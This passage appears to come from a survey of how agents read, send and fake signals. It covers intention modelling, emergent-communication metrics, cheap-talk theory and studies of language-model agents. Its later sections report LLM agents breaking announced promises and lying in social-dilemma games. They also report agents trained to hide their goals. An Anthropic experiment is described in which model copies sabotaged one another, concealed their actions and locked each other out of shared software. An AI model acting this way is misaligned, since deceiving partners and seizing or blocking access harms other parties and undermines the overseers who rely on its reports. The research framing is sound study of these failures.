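Some failures in Khatua and colleagues' pairs of coding agents came from broken promises, whereas the agents in Destefanis and Aste's study never reached an agreement. Destefanis and Aste conclude that somebody has to be responsible for each point where two agents' work meets. Naming one agent as coordinator in its instructions did not establish that responsibility or reliably improve success.

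## Reading the signals of other agents

The teams that failed to write the invoice program had discussed rounding beforehand, so exchanging messages was not enough. A signal helps only if someone notices it, interprets it correctly and acts on it.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) divides the failures of language-model agents in a similar way. The message format may leave out information the receiver needs, the sender may not pick out the relevant evidence, or the receiver may use the message incorrectly. For example, suppose one agent knows which of two types of connector a job requires, and another knows which type has arrived. If each reports only how likely it thinks a match is, both report 50%, whichever types are involved. Both reports are accurate, but neither agent learns anything from them. If either agent had named the type it knew about, the other could have worked out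 whether the two matched.

### What a turn signal means

A driver is waiting to pull out of a side road. She can go if the approaching car is about to turn into that road, but not if it is going straight on. Suppose 20% of cars turn here. The signal is on for 90% of the cars that turn and for 5% of those that don't, perhaps because a few drivers forgot to cancel it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a signalling car will turn is

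P(turn | signal) = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 ÷ 0.22 = 0.82

Now suppose local drivers become careless, so that the signal is on for only 60% of cars that turn and for 30% of cars that don't. The same calculation now gives a 33% chance (0.12 ÷ 0.36) that a signalling car will turn. The waiting driver, who learned what signals mean under the old habits, still puts the chance at 82%.

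| Drivers' habits | Chance of turning if the signal is on | Chance of turning if the signal is off |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 82% | 2.6% |
| New | 33% | 12.5% |

If she pulls out whenever she thinks the chance of a turn is at least 75%, she will now be wrong two times in three, because she still acts on the signal as before although its meaning has changed. A more cautious driver, who wants to be 95% sure, is safe under both sets of habits because she waits to see whether the car slows down, but this means the signal is of little use to her.

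The first driver could discover the change by counting how many signalling cars turn. If only three of the next ten do, she has good reason to revise her estimate, because under the old habits three or fewer would turn in only about one in 2,000 such samples. But she has to keep watching what cars do after they signal, and ten mistakes could be dangerous. A visitor who passes the junction once can't learn this way.

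### Ways to infer an intention

When there is no message, an observer can infer an agent's intention by comparing its behaviour with what each possible goal would require, as in the legibility formula. This needs little data, but the observer must know which goals are possible and what the agent tries to minimise. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) points out that some earlier learning systems relied on a fixed library of goals, which isn't available in many settings.

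A network can also be trained to predict what other agents will do next from what they have done so far. The designer doesn't have to list their possible goals, but the network needs many examples and may do badly with agents unlike those it learned from. Some tasks also require predicting more than the next action. The next action is all that matters in rock-paper-scissors, but a chess player also needs to anticipate how the game will develop over later moves.

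Many recent systems instead learn a compact code, a short list of numbers that summarises another agent's intention, and feed it to the learning agent's policy as an extra input. The numbers have no preset meanings. During training, a second network must predict something about the other agent from the code alone, so the code has to contain useful information. ToM-net, an early example, learned one code for an agent's lasting character and another for its current state of mind. Among later systems, LIAM trains the code to predict the other agent's next action and current observation, while OMG trains it to predict a future state of the environment.

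### Learning which prediction matters

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues argue that designers shouldn't fix this choice in advance, because the most useful information depends on the task. Their system, MIX, learns several codes and a way to combine them:

1. Four networks called encoders each read the agent's own observation and its previous action. They have a memory, so their output also reflects earlier steps. Each produces one code.
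2. During training, each code has to predict something different: the other agents' next actions, what they currently observe, the state of the game a step or two ahead, or the agent's own future rewards.
3. A further network converts the four codes to a common length and gives each a weight at every position in the list. At each position, the four weights add up to 1.
4. The agent adds up the weighted codes and uses the result, together with its observation, to choose an action.

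Training adjusts the weights based on how well the agent plays, but adjusts each encoder based only on that encoder's own predictions. The agent needs the other agents' private information only during training.

Earlier systems had predicted future rewards but had made little use of them in choosing actions. To learn the reward code, MIX has to pick out the total reward that actually followed from a batch of totals that followed at other moments. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues justify this code with a proposition about value uncertainty, meaning how unsure the agent is of the reward it will eventually collect:

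H(G | o, z) ≤ H(r) − I(z; r) + C

G is the agent's total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, o is its current observation, and z is the reward code. r is the sequence of rewards over the next few steps. H is entropy, and I(z; r) is the mutual information between z and r, the amount by which knowing z reduces the entropy of r. C is the uncertainty about rewards after those steps.

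The proof splits G into the reward from the next few steps and the reward from later ones. The entropy of a sum is at most the sum of the entropies of its parts, so the two parts can be bounded separately. Extra information never increases entropy on average, so leaving z out of the later part can only raise the bound. This gives C, which doesn't depend on the code. Since r determines the early part, the early part is no more uncertain than r. Leaving o out of the early part then gives H(r | z), which equals H(r) − I(z; r) by definition.

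Suppose the next few rewards could follow any of four equally likely sequences, so H(r) is 2 bits. A code that narrows these down to two provides 1 bit of information and lowers the limit from 2 + C to 1 + C.

Lowering the limit does not guarantee lower uncertainty, however. The limit ignores what the agent already observes, so a code that repeats the observation lowers the limit as much as one that adds something new. An agent can also be quite certain of a bad result. The proposition is a reason to try the reward code, but only experiments can show whether the code helps.

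### How well the mixture worked

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested MIX in a three-card version of poker, a chase with one prey and three predators, a food-gathering game for two agents, and a football game against six computer-controlled players. They compared it with three earlier systems, LIAM, OMG and MeLIBA, and with an agent that had no model of the other agents.

MIX did at least as well as the alternatives in most settings, and its lead was largest when the other agents varied most in how they played. LIAM also did well in poker, where a hand lasts only two or three steps. OMG matched MIX in some versions of food gathering and slightly beat it in one, but in one version of the chase it did worse than using no model. Every system generally did worse with agents it had not trained with.

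Every agent that used only one of the four codes did poorly in at least one game. The reward code had the most influence in two of the four games. In poker, the emphasis shifted towards future states and what the opponent observes, including its hidden card. Compared with using no model, the extra networks raised the time per decision from 1.8 to 5.2 milliseconds and the training time from 3.2 to 4.3 hours.

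A code that predicts an agent's own reward might show that the agent is in trouble without showing what other agents intend. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues checked this by training a simple classifier to identify the agent's opponent from the code. Its accuracy was well above chance, so the code does contain information about the other agents. However, the test only shows that the code can be used to identify an opponent's style of play, not to predict its next move or the plan behind it.

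The other agents in these tests also had fixed policies. MIX can learn that drivers in different towns signal differently, but the experiments don't test how it would perform if drivers in one town changed how they signal. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues leave the study of agents that evolve between meetings to future work.

### Do agents represent intentions without being told to?

MIX models other agents because its designers built that in. An earlier paper, *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018), tested whether ordinary learning agents come to represent others' intentions on their own. Three agents were trained to cover three landmarks, one each, and could see one another but not send messages.

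After training, the researchers recorded the activity inside each agent's network. They trained a linear decoder, which can only add up weighted numbers, to use this activity to predict which landmark another agent would end up covering. The decoder was right 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The extended version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), reports 55% to 80%. Predictions were better than chance even at the first step, possibly because each agent tends to go to the nearest landmark.

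The same decoder did little better than chance when given the agents' raw observations, so the network had turned the positions it observed into something closer to a forecast. Successful decoding shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show that the agent uses it.

A second experiment showed that some of these agents relied little on reading their partners. Matiisen and colleagues paired one trained agent with two simple ones that always went to the same landmarks, leaving one landmark free. In one training run, the third agent had learned to go to landmark 3 in 99% of successful episodes, and the original team covered all three landmarks 48% of the time. With the simple partners, the third agent's team succeeded 78% of the time when landmark 3 was free, but only 5% when landmark 1 was free and 2% when landmark 2 was. The simple partners were very easy to predict, but the agent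 had learned a convention that worked only with its original team.

Shuffling the agents' order in each episode kept them from assuming which partner was which, and made success rates similar with familiar and unfamiliar partners. The decoding experiment had used agents trained this way because, if an agent has a favourite landmark, a decoder can predict its behaviour without using any information from its partner's network. Training several versions of each agent improved teamwork among trained agents but did not close the gap with unfamiliar ones.

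### Sending is not the same as being heard

The same distinction between having information and using it applies to messages. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where the messages it receives change its behaviour. They found that most measures then in use tested only signalling.

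Pairs of agents whose interests only partly overlapped were trained to play a simple game. In each round, both agents saw a new random table of what each would earn for every combination of actions. They exchanged messages without penalty, then acted at the same time.

Agents can appear to communicate even when the receivers learn nothing from the messages. In an experiment by Lowe and colleagues, an agent learned to send different messages before different actions, and the mutual information between message and action averaged 0.202, where zero would mean no relation. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so the receivers could not learn anything from what was sent. The senders' original messages still predicted their actions about as well, with a score of 0.198.

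The explanation is that the same layers of the network produced both the action and the message. To choose good actions, these layers have to group situations by the action that suits them, and the messages then tend to differ between groups as a side effect. The score was 0.171 even when the part that produced messages received no training, but it fell to 0.028 when a separate network produced them.

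Lowe and colleagues tested listening directly by measuring what they call the causal influence of communication. They gave the receiver each possible message, kept everything else the same, and measured how much the receiver's action probabilities changed. In games with two actions per player, the influence was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of rounds. With eight actions, the share rose to 99.9%. The receivers had little reason to listen, because the reward table already gave them nearly all the information in the messages.

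Checking only whether messages correlate with a receiver's actions can miss cases where the receiver is using the messages. Suppose the two corridor robots sometimes need to pass each other and sometimes need to stop face to face to hand over a parcel. One always announces its side truthfully. The other chooses the same side to pass and the opposite side to hand over the parcel. If both tasks are equally common, the receiver goes right half the time whichever message it hears, so the overall correlation is zero even though every choice depends on the message.

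Removing the messages after training can mislead in the opposite direction. Networks often do badly with unfamiliar inputs, so an agent may fail when all the messages it receives are replaced with zeros, even if they never contained useful information. Hill and colleagues found only a small drop in performance when they did this, which is good evidence that the invented signal hardly mattered, whereas a large drop would have been harder to interpret.

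### Later tests of listening

Researchers adopted the distinction but disagreed about what should count as listening. The review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) endorses testing whether messages causally influence the receiver, since a receiver can ignore even very informative signals. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead trains a classifier to predict a receiver's actions from the messages it received. This test is easier but gives weaker evidence of listening, because messages may predict actions only because sender and receiver are reacting to the same thing.

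*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a weak requirement and adds a stricter version. The original definition is met if a single message changes behaviour in any way, even harmfully. *Emergent Language* (2024) instead broadens the definition to include a receiver that processes a message and then rejects it. This seems reasonable for a cautious driver who sees a turn signal and decides not to rely on it, but a test based only on her actions can't distinguish her from a driver who never noticed the signal.

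*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) had language-model agents send each other numbers while playing simple games. Receivers' decisions were significantly related to the numbers in 21 of 60 testable combinations of model, game and personality in one condition and in 23 of 57 in another, with no detectable link in the rest. Random numbers presented in the same way were related to decisions no more often than chance would produce.

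Some language-model agents now exchange the numbers inside their networks instead of text, which is meant to lose less information. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) tested whether the content of these messages matters by swapping in a message about a different problem from the same test. They used two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on sets of mathematics problems. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

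| Test and model size | Total effect of the message | Effect of a message about another problem | Extra effect of the correct message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4 billion | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8 billion | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4 billion | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |

In the first row, receiving any message of this kind lowered the model's performance, but the relevant content made up for most of the loss, so the net effect was small. The last row shows a large gain from communication, but more than half of it remained when the message was about the wrong problem. The second row is based on only 60 problems, so its figures are less certain.

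Even relevant content does not prove that a second agent is useful, because the receiver might have produced the same content itself. Zhang and Emu therefore also compared the sender's message with one that the receiver generated using a similar amount of computation. They found that the value of relevant content differed from the value of having another agent.

### Signalling through position

Agents can also coordinate without a message channel, by watching where the others are. In *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2022), three pursuers had to catch an evader that ran towards the widest gap between them. Each pursuer could see everyone's position but had no other signal.

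The pursuers earned a large reward only for a capture, which slow, untrained pursuers would almost never achieve. Grupen and colleagues therefore began training with pursuers 1.2 times as fast as the evader and gradually slowed them down. At first, the pursuers also gathered experience by running straight at the evader. Once trained, they could catch an evader that moved twice as fast as they did.

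Three other strategies failed once the pursuers' speed fell to 80% of the evader's. In the first, every pursuer simply chased the evader. In the second, the pursuers followed a hand-designed plan to encircle it. In the third, the pursuers had the same training but couldn't see one another. This third group learned fixed roles and always approached from the same angles, much like the agents with favourite landmarks. Pursuers that could see their teammates also had preferred angles but adjusted them during the chase.

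To measure the signalling, Grupen and colleagues calculated the mutual information between one pursuer's action and a teammate's action at the next step. It reached 0.375 bits per step for their pursuers and at most 0.15 bits for the others. If a teammate were equally likely to move left or right next, 0.375 bits would let a pursuer guess the move correctly 84% of the time, and 0.15 bits would allow 72%. The mutual information rose as the pursuers became slower and had to coordinate more closely.

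This measure is a version of the average relation that Lowe and colleagues criticised, with an action in place of the message. It can also be too high, because two pursuers that react to the same evader will move in related ways even if neither watches the other. Grupen and colleagues saw a small increase of this kind among pursuers that ignored their teammates, and called it "phantom coordination". The pursuers that couldn't see one another failed, which is stronger evidence that teammates' positions mattered. But this doesn't show whether pursuers that could see their teammates inferred their plans or only reacted to their positions.

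### Agents that speak different languages

A receiver can notice a message and act on it but still misunderstand it. *Learning to communicate in a decentralized environment* (Goldman, Allen and Zilberstein, 2006) gives the example of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. Its design teams received each other's calculations intact but didn't know that some used metric units and others imperial, so the spacecraft followed the wrong path and was lost.

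Goldman and colleagues study agents that must learn one another's language while working together. Each agent keeps a table of probabilities for what the other's words might mean. For example, two agents might want to meet on a grid of four squares, which one calls 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other calls A, B, C and D. The first agent already knows that A means 2.

It now hears "C" for the first time. C can't mean 2, so the agent gives 1, 3 and 4 a probability of one third each and tries square 1. It learns something whether or not the other agent is there. If it is, C means 1, and B must mean 3 or 4. If not, C means 3 or 4, with equal probability.

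Goldman and colleagues prove that agents using this approach eventually act as well as if they had shared a language from the start, at least in the situations they meet from then on. The proof has three main conditions:

- Sending messages costs nothing.
- The languages can describe everything the agents observe and every action they can take.
- After a wrong interpretation, later observations make the correct one look more likely than the mistaken one.

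A careless receiver is most likely to fail to meet the last condition. The waiting driver, for example, can correct her belief about turn signals only if she sees where the cars go. Goldman and colleagues suggest that the orbiter might have survived if it could have detected that it was getting too close to the surface and reinterpreted its instructions. Only two systems of units were likely, so one clear contradiction might have been enough. But the proof doesn't cover damage done before the agents learn.

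Languages with more structure took fewer turns to learn but more computation. On a grid of 25 by 25 squares, an agent needed about 156 turns to learn a separate name for every square, and 27 turns to learn a system of coordinates. But a failed guess about coordinates might mean that either number was wrong, or both, so the agent had to consider up to 13,812 possible belief states at once, and learning took 119 seconds instead of half a second. Telling the agent how many coordinates it had got right removed most of this extra computation.

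In a larger test, two agents jointly controlled pumps and valves in a factory, and each had to learn 100 words. Learning them all took about 12,000 steps. After 2,900 steps, the agents knew 25% of the words but had earned only about 6% of the reward they would collect over the whole period. After 6,200 steps, they knew half the words and had earned about 27%. At a constant rate of earning, they would have had 24% and 52% by those points. The agents therefore earned much less than the share of words they knew would suggest while they only partly understood the language.

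These agents had fixed languages and already knew what to do once they understood each other. Goldman and colleagues leave aside the harder case where agents must also learn how to act.

### Robots that read and signal intentions

In most joint tasks, each party has to read the other's intentions and reveal its own. *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2018) tested both abilities in one robot. In each round, a person picked up a cup on the left or right, and the robot had to take one from the other side. The robot then chose one of two bins to empty its cup into, and the person had to use the same bin.

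The robot recognised the person's choice either early, by tracking the movement of a blue glove, or late, by detecting that a cup was gone from the table. It then moved to the bin with either predictable or legible motion. Eighteen students tried all four combinations.

Legible motion improved people's ratings of how fluently the team worked and how capable the robot was. Early recognition alone did not significantly improve the performance measures. Fourteen of the 18 participants thought one version was significantly better than the rest. Of these, half chose the robot that combined early recognition with legible motion, 28% chose legible motion with late recognition, 14% chose early recognition with predictable motion, and 7% chose the version with neither early recognition nor legible motion.

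The votes favoured the combination, but the effects of the two abilities were not additive. Many participants tried to pour at the same time as the robot instead of finishing quickly. People and robot moved together least when the robot had neither ability, and most when it had only one. Chang and colleagues suggest that a robot that started early and moved directly, or started late and moved indirectly, kept a more consistent pace that people could join.

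They also excluded trials in which the glove tracking failed and the person had to reach for a cup more than twice. The results therefore show how the robot performs when it reads people correctly. A robot that misreads a person and takes the cup they were reaching for might well do worse than one that waits.

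## False signals, exploitation and collusion

In most of these experiments, the robots and people wanted the same outcome, so a wrong signal was an accident. Many agents also meet others whose interests differ from theirs. A buyer and a seller, or two drivers who both want to go first, have reasons to mislead each other and to exploit whatever they can predict about the other's behaviour. Among such agents, more signalling and predictability can make things worse.

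### When talk is cheap

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can enforce it. When two robots meet in a corridor, "I'm going right" is cheap talk, but the other robot can rely on it. Both robots need to get past, so the sender gains nothing by announcing one side and taking the other.

Matching pennies is the opposite case. Two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. The first player wins 1 from the second if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the second player announces "heads". If the first player believed this and showed heads, the second would do better to show tails. The first player therefore ignores the announcement, and the second has no reason to prefer one message to another. Game theorists call this babbling.

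MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* give general results about equilibria, where nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. If sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, neither side does better in equilibrium than it would if the sender's messages were meaningless.

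*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses communication between agents whose interests only partly align. Suppose a robot knows how urgent its delivery is, on a scale from 0 to 1 where every value is equally likely. The lift's control program doesn't know the urgency, but aims to give the robot a priority equal to it. The robot aims for a priority that is higher by an amount b, its bias. Each agent's loss is the square of the difference between the priority given and its own target.

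Exact reports can't last, because if the controller believed each number, the robot would add b to it. If the controller then subtracted b, the robot would add 2b.

With a bias of 0.12, the robot can truthfully make a vaguer report, saying only whether its urgency is below or above 0.26. The controller answers each report with the middle of its range, which is 0.13 for "low" and 0.63 for "high". A robot with an urgency of 0.2 would like a priority of 0.32, its urgency plus the bias. That is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so its best report is "low", which is true.

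The boundary has to be the point where the robot doesn't mind which message it sends. If the range below a boundary has length L₁ and the range above it has length L₂, the controller's two answers lie L₁/2 below the boundary and L₂/2 above it. Their midpoint is then (L₂ − L₁)/4 above the boundary, and it must equal the priority that the robot wants there, which is b above the boundary. Therefore

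L₂ = L₁ + 4b

Each range is longer than the one below it by 4b, so a larger bias leaves room for fewer ranges. Biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 allow at most 7, 4, 3 and 2 ranges respectively. At 0.25 and above there is only one range, so the robot's message carries no information. Babbling is also an equilibrium at every bias, because the robot has no reason to send an informative message to a listener who ignores it. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in the proof that equilibria with these ranges exist, but the theorem still holds.

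In laboratory studies, senders tend to reveal more information than the theory predicts. According to *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), receivers can also trust messages too readily, even when they know the sender's incentives.

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the sender's position. Each model saw the true value, its bias and the payoff rule, then wrote a short message. At a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium conveys 18% of the available information. The models' messages conveyed 82% on average, excluding one model that ignored the required format too often.

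The models typically stated the true value plus their bias. A receiver that has seen many such messages can subtract the bias and recover the truth, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing. But a receiver that takes the number at face value gives the sender its highest payoff. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When told how many ranges the equilibrium had, reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of messages, so they could be strategically vague but rarely were unless prompted.

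### What predictability can cost

In matching pennies, a player can lose without sending any message. Suppose the first player wins when the coins match, and the second player shows heads 70% of the time. Once the first player knows this, it shows heads in every round. It wins one point in 70% of rounds and loses one point in the other 30%, so the second player loses 0.4 points per round on average. If the second player shows heads with probability p and the first player knows p, the second player's average loss is |2p − 1| points per round. Its only safe policy is therefore to show each side with equal probability.

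The opponent can infer the habit from past rounds. A fair coin gives 14 or more heads in 20 rounds about 6% of the time, so a result like that is only weak evidence of a habit. It gives 70 or more in 100 rounds about once in 25,000 attempts, so that result is strong evidence. An opponent can therefore beat an agent by using the same past behaviour that a teammate uses to coordinate with it. But the exploiter now always shows heads, which makes it predictable too. If the second player notices and switches to tails, it wins every round.

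Agents can exploit each other even when they share some interests. Two drivers at a merge both want to avoid a crash, but each would rather go first. If everyone knows that a self-driving car always brakes, other drivers can cut in front of it without risk. A car that never brakes would gain from being just as predictable, provided other drivers knew this in time to give way. Predictability therefore harms an agent when it shows others how to take advantage of it, but can help when it shows them that trying would fail.

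### Training agents to share or hide a goal

Designers can adjust how much an agent's behaviour gives away. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent that knew which of two goals was worth reaching. A second agent, which didn't know, later had to work it out by watching. The first agent learned to maximise

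(expected reward) + β × I(A; G | S)

where I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between its action A and its goal G, given its current situation S. A positive β rewards the agent for revealing its goal, and a negative β rewards it for hiding it.

Suppose an agent's goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. From a certain square, the agent steps left with probability 0.9 if its goal is on the left and 0.1 if its goal is on the right, and otherwise steps right. Seeing this step gives an observer 0.53 bits of information about the goal. If the agent steps up from that square whatever its goal, the step gives no information.

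In the first test, the goals were the top two corners of a grid of 5 by 5 squares. With a β of 0.025, the agent immediately moved towards the side its goal was on. With a β of −0.025, it went straight up and turned only when it had to. This path was no longer than the first, so hiding the goal did not delay the agent. The second agent took about 30% longer to reach the goal after watching an agent trained to hide it than after watching one trained to share it.

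In a second game, each agent had to pick up a key before it could open a door. The first agent could take a key that fitted only the correct door, or hide its goal by making a detour to a master key that fitted both. When trained to hide its goal, it made the detour from about half of its starting positions. The second agent started nearer the doors. It won or tied almost every time against an agent trained to share or to ignore information, but much less than half the time against one trained to hide it.

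Unlike the legibility formula, this method needs no model of the observer, and the first agent trained entirely alone, which is useful when practising with real opponents would be dangerous or expensive. But mutual information measures what an ideal observer could learn. An agent that always stepped right before heading for the left-hand goal, and left before heading for the right-hand one, would score well on those steps but mislead anyone who didn't know its habits. Strouse and colleagues also assume that the agent knows in advance whether its observer is a friend or an opponent, whereas a quarterback calling out his numbers is observed by both at once.

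### Do language-model agents do what they announce?

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had nine models play six well-known games in groups of three to five players. The researchers picked each model's announcement, told the model it had publicly announced that action, and let it choose its real action in private. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of situations.

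Some of these departures were harmless or even generous. Models departed 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, but only 38.4% of the time when the gain would come at the group's expense. In a fishing game, they often caught fewer fish than announced to stop the lake's stock from collapsing. In another model's ratings of the written reasoning behind 20,428 departures, most of the nine models usually showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. The models gave these promises little weight, perhaps because they had not made them themselves.

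The same researchers, Shi, Zhang and colleagues, therefore let models write their own announcements in *When Agents Lie* (2026). Groups of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, an agent privately planned its action and its message, made its announcement, heard the others' announcements and then acted.

One of the games was the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person eating it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Each diner gains 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner who switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one gets 5 more in value and pays only a fifth of the extra 6, so they end up 3.8 better off whatever the others order.

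Groups of only GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements 96.7% of the time in this game and earned 2 each. Groups of only Llama 4 Maverick agents broke theirs 98.4% of the time but earned 2.99, because they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. An unreliable promise can still be an informative signal, since a listener who knew this habit could have predicted the Llama agents' orders almost perfectly by assuming the opposite of what they announced.

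No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in a game where the reward depended on the group's lowest effort, but broke 61.9% of its promises in one where somebody had to volunteer for an unpleasant job. Where agents broke promises most often, they had already described the deviation in their private plans in more than 90% of cases. The instructions may have encouraged this, because agents had to give their intended action and their announcement separately and were told to maximise their own outcome.

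The greatest losses came in mixed groups. A single Llama agent dining with four GPT agents earned 0.82 per round, while they earned 2.37 each. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but they ordered the expensive one anyway. Speaking last lowered its earnings further, to 0.23 with the GPT agents and −0.10 with the Claude agents, because it heard more announcements and relied on them. These gaps lasted for all ten rounds, although they were much smaller in games where following an announcement did not directly transfer money to the others.

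When Claude and GPT agents dined together, they usually announced the cheap dish in the first round and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, all of them truthfully announced the expensive dish, and their ratings of one another's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. They still earned 2 each, so becoming honest and predictable did not get them the better outcome.

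An agent can break a promise without planning to deceive anyone. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes a Claude agent that called a pair of moves cooperation, although the game's rules defined them as defection. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that an agent can't keep because it lacks the necessary tools or memory. Penalties for lying may do little about either problem, since an agent that misunderstands the rules or its own abilities can break a promise it is trying to keep.

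### Whom to believe

Receivers have to decide which signals to trust. Anthropic tested this in its August 2026 study of its own models. In the first experiment, a listener that couldn't observe its world made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts gave it overlapping reports, each covering part of the truth, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable, but it could in principle find the liar by noticing contradictions.

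Newer models came closer to the results of a listener that excludes the liar as soon as two other scouts contradict it. As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5, one of the newest models tested, stayed near 0.85. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, points out that real agents may have many more sources and that some may collude. Identifying the liar depends on honest scouts outnumbering it. If two of the four scouts told the same false story, contradictions alone would show that somebody was lying but not who.

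The second experiment tested the opposite mistake, disregarding a source that is right. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. For example, all four agents might know the same three points in favour of the first candidate, while each also knows a different point in favour of the second. Each agent then prefers the first candidate, although the group as a whole knows four points in favour of the second and only three in favour of the first. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. To solve it, agents have to volunteer what only they know, and the others have to take it seriously.

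In 400 trials, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Guessing would have been right half the time, so most models did worse with the shared facts than they would have with none.

Making agents generally more suspicious would help with the lying scout but make it even harder for a lone dissenter to convince the group. Anthropic concludes that trust has to depend on the source and the circumstances, as it does in human institutions. For example, a court may discount the testimony of someone with an interest in the case but still protect a lone witness.

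### Mistaking conflicting orders for hostility

Agents can also be wrong about why others are getting in their way. In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. Each had four hours, only one could succeed, and none knew about the others at first.

The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work and assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when each was only following its instructions. They began to sabotage one another, conceal what they were doing and, in many runs, shut the others out of the system. Each hostile act gave the others real evidence of hostility. Being copies of one model did not help the agents understand each other, although an agent that had asked what it would do in the others' position might have guessed that they had different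 orders.

Some agents did work this out. They left messages explaining their goals, apologised, removed the harmful programs they had written and asked a human to decide. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in such a truce or another settlement that all three agents accepted. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. In some Mythos runs, however, one agent first locked the others out and only later restored their access. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action sooner, so the improvement did not simply follow from greater ability.

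An honest message was enough here because the conflict came only from the agents' incompatible orders, which a human could resolve. If three companies had deliberately sent the agents to compete for the same software, explaining their goals would not have ended the conflict.

### Making signals credible

When interests conflict, a sender needs a way to show that it is telling the truth. A costly signal does this if liars lose more by sending it, or gain less from it, than honest senders do. Suppose quick access to a lift is worth 5 to a robot with an urgent delivery and 2 to any other robot. If claiming to be urgent is free, every robot will claim it. If there is a fee of 3, only the urgent robots gain by paying it. The fee has to lie between 2 and 5, so the designer must know roughly what access is worth to each kind of robot. A fee of 3 also takes away most of the urgent robots' benefit.

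Verification can avoid some of that waste. If the controller checks one claim in ten and fines a false one more than 20, an ordinary robot that lies expects to lose more than the 2 it could gain, while an honest robot pays nothing. This works only if someone can establish the truth and collect the fine. A robot's cargo is easier to verify than its intentions, which show only once it has acted. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where a sender loses nothing by lying, and verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold facts but not lie, as two ends of a continuum.

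The other main remedies change what happens after an agent acts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them using six language models and four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. In the table, 0% is what agents would earn if everyone were selfish, and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

| Remedy | What it requires | Average result |
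|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 7% |
| Repeated games | The same partner, a memory of past rounds and no known last round | 59% |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | A lasting identity, accurate records and more games to come | 32% |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners too | The same, plus the ability to use a longer history | 23% |
| Mediator | A trusted third party that acts for the players by publicly known rules | 70% |
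| Contract | Actions that can be observed and payments that can be enforced | 80% |

A contract would solve the diner's dilemma. If anyone who ordered the expensive dish had to pay the others 4, the temptation of 3.8 would disappear. The diners would not have to trust one another, as long as someone could see the orders and enforce the payments.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each type of remedy can support full cooperation among rational players, given suitable rules and enough expected future rounds. But universal selfishness also remains an equilibrium under all of them, so the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation. When the researchers simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned most, results under repeated games, mediators and contracts rose to 99% or 100%. The low average scores therefore partly reflect weaker models in the mix.

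Reputation was surprisingly ineffective at encouraging cooperation. Models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, which removes much of the reason to build a good record. Giving the models more information about a partner's past made the results slightly worse.

Reputation is also harder to establish among software agents than among people. A person who cheats faces the consequences, but Anthropic points out that someone can copy an agent or repurpose it at will. A record is little use if a dishonest agent can return under a new name, or if a developer has replaced the model behind a trusted name. Reputation therefore requires an identity that is hard to replace and a record that tracks changes to the agent.

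### Agents that think alike

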